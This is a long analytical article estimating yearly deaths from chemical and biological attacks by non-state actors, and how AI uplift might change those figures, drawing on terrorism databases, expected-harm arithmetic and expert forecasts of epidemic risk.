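# Comparing the expected harm of chemical and biological attacks aided by AI

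## The two kinds of attack and the two ways of adding up harm

Chemical weapons injure or kill by poisoning, and biological weapons do so mainly by causing disease. Treaties ban both, but individuals, cults, terrorist groups and insurgents have used them or tried to. Since about 2023, governments and AI developers have worried that AI systems could help more people do the same. Chemical attacks by such individuals and groups have been more common and easier to carry out than biological ones, and each kills a limited number of people. Most biological attacks have killed few people or none, but one that started an epidemic could kill far more than any chemical attack. Which risk is larger depends a good deal on how one adds up the harm.

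AI developers have to divide their testing and safeguards between chemical and biological misuse, and if they look only at worst cases, they may guard too lightly against more likely attacks. Governments face the same choice when they write rules for developers or share intelligence with them. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that the current balance leans too far towards pandemics.

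### What counts as chemical and what as biological

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines a chemical weapon as a chemical that someone uses to cause intentional death or harm through its toxic properties. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon therefore depends largely on intent. Chlorine at a waterworks is not a weapon, but it becomes one when somebody means to poison people with it, whether or not the treaty lists it.

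Counts of chemical attacks therefore include many with substances that most people would not think of as weapons. Vakkalanka, Parker Cote and colleagues (2015), in *Chemical and Biological Terrorist Attacks Identified through the Global Terrorism Database*, found 191 chemical attacks between 1970 and 2012. In 71 of them the attackers used an irritant or a corrosive such as acid, so an average over all chemical attacks combines very different kinds of attack.

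The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines biological weapons as weapons that disseminate disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill humans, animals or plants. UNODA's *Biological weapons* also warns that the resulting diseases could spread rapidly across borders, but this is true only of some agents, such as smallpox, which passes from person to person. Anthrax in practice sickens only the people exposed to the release itself.

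This division matters more for counting deaths than the one between chemistry and biology. An agent that does not spread from person to person can kill only people exposed to the original release. This limits the deaths from any chemical attack and from some biological ones, though the limit can be high because some agents can cover a large area. An epidemic attack, meaning the deliberate release of a disease agent that then spreads from person to person, has no such limit, because each case can produce more cases. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological*, a paper on how to measure AI's effect on biological risk, names this capacity to "self-amplify" as the difference between biological threats and chemical ones. Many past biological attacks used agents that lack this capacity. The anthrax letters sent through the American post in 2001, for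 example, harmed only the people whom the spores reached, much as a poison would have.

Toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce, make it harder to separate chemical attacks from biological ones. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention cover them, and the OPCW treats them as both chemical and biological weapons. Ricin, for example, is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of its lists of controlled chemicals, and UNODA names it among the agents that past biological weapons programmes tried to produce.

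Researchers differ on whether to classify toxins, which are poisons from living organisms, as chemical or biological weapons. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, publishes the Global Terrorism Database. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) classifies weapons made from toxic substances of biological origin as biological. Vakkalanka and colleagues used the same database but classified ricin as chemical and botulinum toxin as biological, although both are toxins. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, used a second START database, which covers only unconventional weapons. Its compilers labeled toxins separately because of "contention" over where they belong, and also marked those that are primarily chemical or primarily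 biological. Tin and colleagues followed those marks and counted ricin as biological.

How toxins are classified has a large effect on the totals. Of the 123 biological events that Tin and colleagues report, 51 involved ricin and another 13 botulinum toxin, together just over half. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), START's summary of a later edition of the same database, gives nearly the same share, 51 percent. It adds that the database shows no biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 with anything other than a toxin, so counting toxins as chemical would leave no biological events in those years.

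Classifying ricin as a chemical or a biological weapon changes only the number of small attacks in each category. It doesn't affect the chance of an epidemic, because a toxin cannot multiply in one victim and pass to the next. The classification still needs to be consistent, or the comparison will include differences caused only by how ricin was counted.

### Risk, expected harm and what AI adds

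*Systems Analysis of Past, Present, and Future Chemical Terrorism Scenarios* (Hoette, 2012), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, adopts Kaplan and Garrick's widely used definition of risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. American planners had ranked biological and nuclear threats above chemical ones because the possible consequences were greater. Hoette objected that consequence is only one component of risk, and wrote that the ease of a chemical attack might make chemical terrorism equally important.

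She offered this as a possibility and did not calculate it. She adopted the version of the triplet from Wyss and coworkers, which replaces probability with difficulty, or how hard an attack is to carry out. An engineer can judge difficulty without guessing at anyone's intentions. But multiplying difficulty by a number of deaths does not give expected deaths, so a comparison in deaths still requires probabilities or rates.

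Two quantities do the job. Frequency is the number of attacks of a given kind that one expects in a year; for rare events it is the yearly probability. Severity is the harm that one attack does, here mainly in deaths. Expected harm is frequency times average severity, summed over all kinds of attack:

expected harm = (frequency₁ × severity₁) + (frequency₂ × severity₂) + …

The result is in expected deaths per year. "Expected" means a long-run average, which may be very different from the number of deaths in any actual year. The sum also has to count unlike scenarios separately. If an analyst multiplies the average severity of past biological attacks, nearly all of them small, by their frequency, the calculation leaves out the epidemic scenario.

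Walsh pairs each attack scenario with a second version in which the attacker also has an AI system. AI raises the risk if it increases the probability or the consequence, unless the other falls by more. This exception can matter because the two are connected. A more severe outbreak may bring a stronger public health response, which would limit deaths. Uplift is how much more able a person is to carry out an attack with AI than with other available tools. Added harm is expected harm with the AI system available minus expected harm without it.

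A small uplift can produce a large proportional increase in harm. Walsh gives the example of an attack that would kill 100,000 people and requires success at five steps in a row. For the chance of success at each step, he used scores that biosecurity experts had given to written answers in an OpenAI test, in which half the participants had a chatbot as well as the internet. Expected harm was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, an increase of 1,200. Those totals imply overall chances of success of 0.5 and 1.7 percent. If all five steps were equally hard, raising the chance of passing each from about 35 percent to about 44 percent would be enough to more than triple the overall chance of success.

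The figure of 1,200 deaths is not an estimate of real harm, because a mark for a written plan is not the probability of carrying it out, as Walsh acknowledges. OpenAI also found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The figure is per attempt, so converting it to deaths per year would require knowing how many people try each year, which may be the hardest number to find.

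### Two invented risks

Suppose a society faces two dangers (the numbers are made up). Small attacks happen ten times a year and kill five people each. A large attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year and would kill a million people.

| | Small attacks | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10 a year | 0.001 a year |
| Severity | 5 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |
| Expected harm | 50 deaths a year | 1,000 deaths a year |
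| Deaths in 999 years out of 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The large attack has twenty times the expected harm of the small attacks, but almost everyone who lives in this society will see only the small attacks kill people. Over 35 years, the span of the START database that Binder describes, the chance of seeing no large attack is 0.999 to the power of 35, or about 97 percent. Over a century it is still about 90 percent. Someone who estimated the danger from the record alone would most likely put the expected deaths from a large attack at zero, which is a thousand deaths a year too low.

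The large attack belongs to the tail, the rare outcomes at the most severe end of the possible range. Tail-focused accounting ranks risks by their worst plausible outcomes, or gives large events more than proportional weight. If we compare only the worst single event of each kind, the large attack is 200,000 times as bad as a small one. Expected harm also takes frequency into account, and small attacks are 10,000 times as frequent, so the large attack's expected harm is 20 times that of the small attacks.

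Someone who uses expected harm to correct for worst-case thinking gives small attacks credit for their frequency, but still counts the million deaths in full. For the two risks to be equal, the small attacks would have to be more frequent by the same factor that they are less severe. Hoette's suggestion about chemical terrorism therefore depends on both how much more frequent and how much less severe chemical attacks would be, and ease of attack affects only their frequency.

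The break-even point is the value of an assumption at which the two totals are equal. In the example, with everything else fixed, it is a yearly chance of one in 20,000 for the large attack. An analyst who puts that chance at one in 1,000 will rank the large attack first, and an analyst who puts it at one in 100,000 will rank it second. Decades without a large attack would not give either analyst much reason to change their estimate.

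### Choices that come before the counting

Real totals depend partly on whose attacks are counted. The database that Tin and colleagues used covers people and groups who act independently of a state, but it excludes purely criminal acts without an ideological motive. It therefore omits poisoners who kill for money, although an AI system could help them as readily as it could help terrorists. START has since built a separate database of criminal cases, and Binder concludes that criminals can mount attacks as sophisticated as those of ideological actors. He also objects to treating insurgents as terrorists. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempts in the main database took place during an active insurgency, and insurgent groups often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorists do.

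Those 284 are fewer than half of the 593 events on file. The rest never got as far as an attempt. Biological agents were involved in 22.3 percent of all events but only 9.9 percent of attacks and attempts, so including plots makes biological weapons look more than twice as prominent. Biological attacks are also hard to count because, as UNODA points out, it would be difficult to tell whether a suspicious outbreak came from nature, an accident or an attack.

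Including attacks by states would change the totals again. Hoette recounts that German forces caused thousands of casualties in a single attack when they released chlorine in Belgium in 1915, and a total that included the world wars would mostly measure what armies did. Leaving states out is reasonable when the question is about AI systems that anyone can use, because a government can hire chemists and biologists and presumably gains less from a chatbot. Hersman and Nelson complain, though, that the attention on lone individuals leaves both states and terrorist groups under-examined. A count of non-state attacks can include terrorist groups, but it still leaves out the risk from states.

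Deaths are the easiest harm to compare, but counting only deaths leaves out most of the victims. Vakkalanka and colleagues counted 416 deaths and 10,358 non-fatal casualties, or about 25 people hurt for each one killed, and nearly all the attacks were chemical. Much of the damage from biological attacks may not be medical. UNODA mentions attacks on livestock and crops that cause food shortages and economic loss, as well as fear and mistrust among the public. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but Tin and colleagues note that thirteen years later the federal budget for biodefence was nearly eleven times what it had been at the time of the attacks. Including injuries would raise the chemical total, and including disruption would raise both totals by amounts that are much harder to estimate, which is the practical argument for comparing only deaths.

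The choice between total harm and added harm can by itself reverse the ranking. In the example of the two invented risks, imagine that AI triples the number of small attacks but raises the chance of the large one by only a twentieth. Small attacks now kill 150 people a year instead of 50, an addition of 100. Expected deaths from the large attack rise from 1,000 to 1,050, an addition of 50. The large attack still causes seven times as much total harm, but AI adds twice as much harm through the small attacks. A developer who wants to know the effect of its own system needs the added figure. Converting a tripling into a number of deaths requires knowing how many people the attacks would kill without AI, so the estimates have to begin there.

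## Estimating yearly deaths from chemical attacks

Most counts of chemical attacks by non-state actors come from two START databases: the Global Terrorism Database, which goes back to 1970, and the unconventional weapons database, which starts in 1990. Multiplying frequency (attacks per year) by average severity (deaths per attack) gives an estimate of yearly deaths. The published figures imply anything from under one death a year to more than forty.

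### How often chemical attacks happen

The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of American strategy against such attacks, relies on a database called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and Nonstate Actors, or POICN. POICN seems to be an earlier version of START's unconventional weapons database. It lists about 400 incidents between 1990 and 2020 in which people with an ideological motive pursued chemical weapons, about 76 percent of all the CBRN terrorism it records. They used a chemical in about half of these incidents. That makes 13 incidents a year, including between six and seven in which a chemical was used. The lower rate is better for estimating deaths because a chemical has to be used to poison anyone.

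Counting plots as attacks also lowers the average number of deaths per attack. Tin and colleagues counted 434 chemical events over the same years, with 965 deaths, and report 2.22 deaths "per attack", although many of the 434 were plots. Multiplying 2.22 by all 434 events gives the 965 deaths, but multiplying it by the number of real attacks would miss perhaps half of those deaths.

Counts from the Global Terrorism Database give a similar frequency. DeLuca, Chai and colleagues (2020), in *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks*, found 383 chemical attacks between 1970 and 2017, or 8.0 a year. Tin, Pepper and colleagues (2021), in *Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks*, found 347 in a period one year longer, or 7.1 a year, partly because they left out events that met only some of the database's criteria for terrorism. Binder's figures from the latest edition of the unconventional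 weapons database work out at 6.8 chemical attacks and attempts a year. An average of about seven a year is therefore fairly reliable, at least for attacks that reached the news.

### Two death totals, 36-fold apart

Estimates of deaths differ much more. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) reports 353 incidents and 44 deaths over 52 years, or 0.85 deaths a year. *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) cites an older US Department of Homeland Security count of 239 chemical attacks between 1950 and 2005, and adds that a chemical attack kills seven people on average. Multiplying these gives 1,673 deaths, or about 30 a year, which is 36 times the first estimate.

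The older count gives more deaths a year than the newer one, despite having fewer attacks a year (4.3 against 6.8), because it has seven deaths per attack and the newer one has 0.12. Neither deaths-per-attack figure is a reliable average for the attacks it is supposed to describe.

The figure of 44 deaths conflicts with other numbers in the same paper. Castro-Delgado and colleagues list the highest death toll in any single incident for each of ten types of chemical. These include tolls of 200, 65 and 60, and together they add up to 459, more than ten times the supposed total for all 353 incidents. The paper also reports a "mean" of 0.18 deaths per incident for nerve agents, but with about 47 such incidents, the one that killed 60 people would alone raise the mean above one. Elsewhere the paper gives nerve agents a mortality rate of 18.18 percent. The "means" are therefore probably the share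 of incidents in which anyone died, and 44 is probably the number of fatal incidents, not deaths.

The paper's figures for the 1995 Tokyo attack, in which the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the subway, are also wrong. Castro-Delgado and colleagues give seven deaths and 500 injuries, but the usual death toll is 13 or 14. Shin, Hertelendy and colleagues (2023), in *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*, found 5,500 injured in the same database, as did Tin, Pepper and colleagues. Castro-Delgado's table also gives 5,500 as the maximum for nerve agents. Seven dead and about 500 hurt is close to the usual toll for the cult's 1994 sarin attack at Matsumoto, so someone may have confused the two.

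The higher figure, 30 deaths a year, has a different fault: it combines the frequency of one set of attacks with the severity of another. Zhu and colleagues multiplied 239 by an average of seven deaths and 51 injuries. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019), which is in their reference list, reports an identical average, calculated from 292 attacks over different years. The result is therefore not a reliable estimate for either set of attacks.

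### A range that can be used

Five studies give totals that can be traced to a single set of incidents. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) gives the lowest total and counts only attacks in which a chemical was the primary weapon. In the table, the yearly figures and the total for Santos and colleagues are calculated from what each study reports.

| Study | What it counts | Incidents | Deaths | Deaths per incident | Deaths a year |
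|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and Ciottone | Chemical as primary weapon, 1970–2019 | 292 | 284 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Binder | All CBRN attacks and attempts, deaths from CBRN effects, 1990–2024 | 284 | 546 | 1.9 | 16 |
| Tin, Pepper and colleagues | All chemical attacks, 1970–2018 | 347 | 921 | 2.7 | 19 |
| Tin and colleagues | Chemical events including plots, 1990–2020 | 434 | 965 | 2.2 | 31 |
| Santos and colleagues | Chemical attacks, 1970–2015 | 292 | about 2,000 | 7 | 44 |

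The estimates differ partly because many attackers used chemicals together with bombs or guns. Tin and Ciottone count 55 fewer attacks and 637 fewer deaths than Tin, Pepper and colleagues, but only 94 fewer injuries. The attacks they left out must have killed many people and injured few, which is more typical of a massacre than of poisoning. DeLuca and colleagues found that attackers used explosives to deliver the chemical in 21 percent of cases, and the blast may have killed more people than the chemical did.

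The same problem probably explains why two studies of the unconventional weapons database report such different death tolls. Tin and colleagues give 980 deaths for all CBRN events up to 2020, while Binder gives only 546 up to 2024, even though his edition covers more years. Tin and colleagues report total fatalities, whereas Binder counts only people known to have died from the effects of the agent. If this is the reason, more than 400 of the 980 died of something other than poison, disease or radiation. Binder's definition is better for comparing chemical with biological harm, since people killed by a bomb's blast would presumably have died without the chemical.

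Binder warns that his total is probably too low, because public sources do not give the number of deaths in 28 of the 284 attacks. If those 28 killed as many people on average as the rest, they would add about 60 deaths to the total and raise the yearly average from 16 to 17. The missing death counts therefore matter little unless one of the 28 was a very large attack, which would be hard to hide. Attacks missing from the databases are a bigger source of uncertainty, because many parts of the world lack the means to detect and report them, as Shin and colleagues point out.

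The highest figure depends on a handful of incidents. Santos and colleagues found that nerve agents were involved in 2.1 percent of attacks, about six, which killed an average of 224 people each. Those attacks account for about 1,350 deaths, or two-thirds of the total. But the deadliest chemical attack that Tin, Pepper and colleagues found in the same database killed 200 people, so Santos and colleagues must have included at least one much larger event that the later study excluded. It was most likely the nerve agent attack near Damascus in August 2013, since Santos and colleagues cite a statement from that year by Médecins Sans Frontières about thousands of Syrians with neurotoxic symptoms. Western governments blamed the Syrian state for that attack. If they were right, it does not belong in a count of non-state attacks.

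Without the figure from Santos and colleagues, the plausible range is about 6 to 31 deaths a year. These are the low and high chemical baselines, and they differ by a factor of five instead of 36. Binder's figure of 16 is the best single estimate. It includes a few biological attacks, but they killed so few people that removing them would hardly change it.

### A few attacks and a few groups

Most attacks kill nobody, although the average is two deaths per attack. Binder found known deaths from CBRN effects in only 65 of 284 attacks, or 23 percent. (His report gives 31.3 percent, which doesn't match those counts.) If Castro-Delgado's 44 is a count of fatal incidents, about one in eight incidents in the other database was fatal. A few very large attacks account for much of the harm. The attack with 200 deaths, a mass murder connected with a cult in Uganda in March 2000, accounts for 22 percent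 of the deaths that Tin, Pepper and colleagues counted over a 49-year period. The Tokyo attack accounts for 41 percent of the injuries.

With a distribution this skewed, the average depends heavily on whether one or two events fall inside the period or meet the definition. Without the Uganda killings, the same study's average would be 15 deaths a year instead of 19. One could argue for leaving them out, since most people wouldn't call a cult's murder of its own followers a chemical attack. An average from a decade without a large event would make chemical attacks look less dangerous than they are.

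Attacks also cluster by group. In POICN, five organisations account for about 100 of the roughly 200 uses of a chemical: the Islamic State, the East Turkistan Liberation Organization, the Taliban, Aum Shinrikyo and the Khmer Rouge. Binder traces the three main surges to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. He treats a peak in 1998 separately because it reflects 22 events that the Chinese government reported that year and attributed to one group. Chinese authorities reported only two other events from 1990 to 2024, so the peak may reflect reporting practices as much as actual attacks.

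This clustering helps explain the fall in attacks after 2016. DeLuca and colleagues found an average of 6 attacks a year before 2011 and 24.9 a year between 2011 and 2017, and attributed much of the rise to the wars in Syria and Iraq. Castro-Delgado and colleagues counted 32 attacks in 2016 but only three to five a year by 2020 and 2021. They suggest that the fall may be due to better intelligence, earlier detection by the police and international pressure on terrorist groups. They doubt that the COVID-19 pandemic was the main cause, because the decline began before it. They also acknowledge gaps in recent reporting, which could account for some of the fall.

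The defeat of the Islamic State seems a better explanation than any general improvement in policing. Almost half of the incidents that Castro-Delgado and colleagues found in the Middle East and North Africa took place in 2016 and 2017, around the time the group lost most of its territory. In Binder's figures, all recorded attacks since 2021 have taken place in Ukraine and Russia, so where attacks happen still depends on where there is a war.

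A forecast based on the recent rate of four attacks a year, with Binder's average of 1.9 deaths per attack, gives about eight deaths a year, half of his long-run figure. The deaths-per-attack average may be out of date, because the share of attacks involving nerve agents fell from 9.3 percent before September 2001 to 1.2 percent afterwards, according to DeLuca and colleagues. But the long-run figure allows for the possibility that another organisation will take up chemical weapons as the Islamic State did, which a forecast based on the last few years excludes.

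### States and ordinary criminals

None of the baselines is meant to include attacks by governments, and adding them would raise the baselines greatly. If the Damascus attack explains the difference between the two studies, it killed more people in one day than the 921 who died in all 347 attacks that Tin, Pepper and colleagues counted. Including it in their total would raise the yearly average from 19 to about 45.

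Counting criminal poisonings would probably raise the number of attacks more than their average severity. The National Academies cite an estimate that the purely criminal cases missing from POICN outnumber the incidents it includes. Researchers who counted terrorists and other offenders together found that about 55 percent of the perpetrators had acted alone. Most of these people presumably wanted to kill one person or a few. Ten such attacks a year with one death each would add ten deaths to Binder's 16. The actual increase could be much larger, since a database built from news reports may miss ordinary murders by poison.

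Broad definitions can also add incidents that do no harm. The *2000 WMD Terrorism Chronology* (Pate, Ackerman and McCloud, 2001) includes criminal cases from around the world, but also hoaxes and pranks. A list like this would give a high frequency of incidents and a very low average number of deaths per incident. Multiplying the two would still give a fair estimate of total deaths if both numbers came from the same list, but the numbers behind the estimate of 30 deaths a year did not.

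### How large a chemical attack could be

Deaths from a chemical attack are limited because a poison does not spread from person to person, but specialists disagree on whether that limit is low enough to ignore the worst cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Threat Chemical Agents*, some expect chemical terrorism to stay small because causing mass casualties would take large volumes of chemicals. Others think terrorist groups' growing interest in chemical weapons could lead to attacks.

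The record so far supports the first camp. In about half a century, the worst non-state attack killed 200 people, and even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained chemists, killed far fewer in Tokyo. But a future attack could kill more, because industry stores toxic chemicals in far greater quantities than any terrorist group has made. An accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984. The National Academies repeat an estimate that 123 sites in the United States held enough to kill a million people or more. That estimate is based on the quantity stored, and a release would kill a million people only if the chemical reached them all in lethal doses, so Bhopal is a better guide to the deaths a very bad release would cause.

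If the tail of chemical attacks consisted only of attacks that kill 5,000 people, one about every 310 years would add 16 deaths a year and double Binder's figure. The absence of such an attack between 1970 and 2021 does little to rule this out. Even if the chance were 5.6 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent probability of seeing none in 52 years. Expected deaths from such attacks would then be about 280 a year. This is a statistical upper limit, not an estimate, but it is nine times the high baseline, and the historical record alone cannot lower it much.

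Attacks on chemical plants provide a second check. The National Academies cite 21 reported attacks over forty years, or about one every two years. These attacks would add 16 deaths a year if about one in 160 killed 5,000 people. Twenty-one attacks are too few to show whether the true proportion is higher or lower, so it has to be judged from how well the sites are protected and how many people live near them.

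There is therefore a limit to how many people a chemical attack could kill, but it is somewhere in the thousands or higher, above the 200 deaths seen so far. Baselines of 6 to 31 deaths a year are based only on past attacks, so an estimate of expected harm needs a separate term for a large attack of a kind that has not yet occurred. If such an attack would kill 5,000 people, each tenth of a percentage point in its yearly probability adds five expected deaths a year.

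## Estimating yearly deaths from biological attacks

Non-state attackers have killed fewer than one person a year with biological weapons, compared with 6 to 31 a year with chemicals. But an epidemic attack could kill millions of people, and this possibility accounts for nearly all the expected deaths from biological attacks. No such attack by a non-state attacker is on record, so any estimate has to rest on models and expert judgement.

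### About one small incident a year

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes its figures from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which lists 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 acts of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each a year. Other counts range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Many of the incidents were hoaxes or threats, or hurt nobody. Only one of the 42 terrorist incidents, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone, and the crimes caused one death.

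Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI policy institute GovAI, cites a separate count of nine deaths between 1970 and 2019, or 0.18 a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one incident a year with "up to tens of deaths". That upper limit is generous, since even ten deaths a year would be more than fifty times the rate in that count. Small attacks are also unlikely to add up to a large total in future. Righetti notes that reaching 1,000 deaths a year would take more than ten attacks a year that each killed more than 100 people.

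Attacks by states have killed far more people than non-state attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War, which caused an average of 330 casualties each. One of them started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, more than 3,000 times as many as non-state attacks killed in half a century. This shows that a deliberate outbreak can spread well beyond the people first exposed, though the deaths from that attack don't belong in a non-state total.

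No non-state attack has caused an epidemic so far, but as with very large chemical attacks, this rules out only a high probability. If the probability were 5.8 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no such attack in fifty years. At that rate, attacks that each killed 2.5 million people would cause an expected 145,000 deaths a year. The record is therefore compatible with almost any estimate from nearly zero to 145,000.

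### Why a short record usually gives too low an average

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that attacks come in only four sizes, and that attacks that kill 100 times as many people are one-tenth as common.

| Deaths in one attack | Share of attacks | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The true average is about 1,100 deaths per attack, and 91 percent of it comes from the one attack in a thousand that kills a million people. If a record covers 50 attacks, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them killed 10,000 people or more. In that case, the recorded average will be around 10 deaths, less than 1 percent of the true average. There is a 95 percent chance that the record contains no attack that killed a million people, and the recorded average will then almost certainly be too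 low. In the other 5 percent of cases, it will be at least 20,000 deaths, which is far too high.

Over many possible histories, the rare overestimates would balance the common underestimates. But we have only one history, and its average is most likely too low.

The invented numbers follow a power law, a rule under which the share of attacks that kill at least *x* people is *x* raised to a fixed negative power:

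share of attacks with at least x deaths = x^(−0.5)

Millett and Snyder-Beattie use this exponent, which earlier researchers had estimated from past biological and chemical attacks together. At one attack a year, it implies a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people or more. The expected deaths depend almost entirely on the assumed maximum death toll of an attack. If that maximum is *M*, the average is 2√M − 1, and if there is no maximum, the average is infinite. The formula gives about 2,000 deaths a year for a maximum of one million, 6,300 for ten million and 20,000 for a hundred million.

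The curve describes biological attacks poorly, though. It predicts that about a third of attacks will kill ten or more people, which would be 13 of the 42 terrorist incidents, but none did. It also includes chemical attacks, which cannot spread from person to person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, although only the number of injured was that high, and then apply the same curve to deaths. A power law helps show how a short record can mislead, but it is weak evidence about how often epidemic attacks will happen.

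### A model of lone attackers

Righetti takes a different approach and breaks the event into steps. His model covers "lone wolves", by which he means one to five people who are not acting on the orders of a terrorist organisation or a state. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The baseline leaves out help from future AI systems, for which he makes separate and higher estimates. Six quantities are multiplied together:

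expected deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × rate of attempts × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

He estimates the first four separately for biologists with a laboratory PhD, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else with enough money to try. His 90 percent ranges are in brackets.

| | Laboratory PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
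|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would succeed outside it | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| People who could do both | 22,000 (2,000–66,000) | 100,000 (4,000–310,000) | 49,000 (2,000–150,000) |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
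| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.35% (0.02–6%) | 0.1% (0–2%) | 0.05% (0–1%) |

The population figures are the most reliable, because Righetti starts from American data on degrees and wealth and scales them up to the world. Laboratory success depends partly on persistence. He assumes that about half of the people still trying give up each time the required effort doubles, so only 8 percent of people who spend a month on an attempt would spend a year on it.

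The operational success rate accounts for everything outside the laboratory that could stop a capable person, including the police. The summary tables label this row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the model uses the figures as success rates. For comparison, he found that 10 of 48 individuals (21 percent) who sought biological agents obtained them. He then adjusted this rate because anyone who had already succeeded at the laboratory work would be unusually able.

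The rate of attempts is the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti gives PhDs a rate ten times that of science graduates, since PhDs are more likely to think of causing an epidemic and to believe they could succeed. As a result, about two-thirds of the baseline risk comes from 150,000 trained biologists, and the 200 million people in the last column contribute a tenth or less.

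Combining the three groups gives about a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, with a range of 0.1 to 8 percent. Most attacks would fail to start an epidemic. Righetti assigns a 40 percent chance that anyone knows of an agent capable of causing one, a 50 percent chance that the attacker chooses correctly, and an 80 percent chance that the outbreak then takes off. These multiply to 16 percent, which he rounds to 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 40 percent. The resulting yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15 percent, or about one every 670 years, with a range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

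He bases his estimate of deaths in an epidemic on natural outbreaks, since nobody has data on deliberate ones. He uses 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. That range runs roughly from a large Ebola outbreak to somewhat less than COVID-19. His final baseline is 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000.

### The baseline of 2,000 is a median

Multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice Righetti's figure. The two differ because he ran the model 100,000 times with different values for each quantity and reported the median result, whereas 2.5 million is close to the mean of his range for deaths in an epidemic. The median of that range would be about one million. The model also mixes means and medians elsewhere. He puts the total number of people who could carry out an attack at 89,000, which is fewer than the 100,000 science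 graduates alone.

Each run of the model gives the expected deaths under one set of assumptions. Someone who doesn't know which set is right has to take the mean of all the runs to get the expected harm. If three equally likely sets gave 500, 2,000 and 20,000 deaths a year, the median would be 2,000 but the mean would be 7,500.

Righetti does not report the mean, but his range allows a rough estimate of it. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that he assumes for most of the inputs, a range of 146 to 35,000 implies a median of about 2,300 and a mean of about 9,000. His range for the yearly chance of an epidemic leads to a similar figure. It implies a mean chance of about 0.4 percent, which gives nearly 10,000 deaths when multiplied by 2.5 million.

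The mean of around 9,000 is therefore the better figure to compare with chemical attacks, since the chemical baselines are also means. It is less robust than the median because it depends heavily on the most pessimistic runs. Righetti warned his reviewers that a lognormal curve can give too much weight to extreme outcomes, and cutting off the top of the range would lower the mean. Still, wide uncertainty about a small probability usually raises expected harm, because the probability could be many times higher than the central estimate but cannot be below zero. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the same point about extinction.

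### What other forecasters estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting, reviewed Righetti's model in March and April 2025 and entered their own estimates. Their combined medians were a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an epidemic (range 0.01 to 1 percent) and 2,000 deaths a year (range 100 to 68,000). The experts alone gave 0.2 percent and 5,000 deaths. The experts' range for deaths, 58 to 237,000, is much wider than Righetti's.

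The two groups differed from Righetti on some of the inputs. The superforecasters thought attempts were more common, and their range for science graduates was about three times as high as his. Both groups gave people without a science degree a lower chance of operational success than he did. They also expected the chance of an epidemic to depend on the attacker's training, whereas he used 20 percent for everyone.

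The similar medians support his estimate less than they seem to, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Individual answers also varied widely, and on several questions two people gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap. If the reviewers' combined range also follows a lognormal curve, their mean would be about 19,000 deaths a year, twice his.

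A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, avoids the anchoring problem because the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters surveyed had not seen Righetti's estimates, although he also worked on the survey. He reports that their median was about 0.3 percent a year, twice his own. He suspects that part of the difference is due to laboratory accidents, which his model excludes. The result supports his order of magnitude, though he and the people surveyed could share mistaken assumptions.

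### Three estimates aimed at extinction

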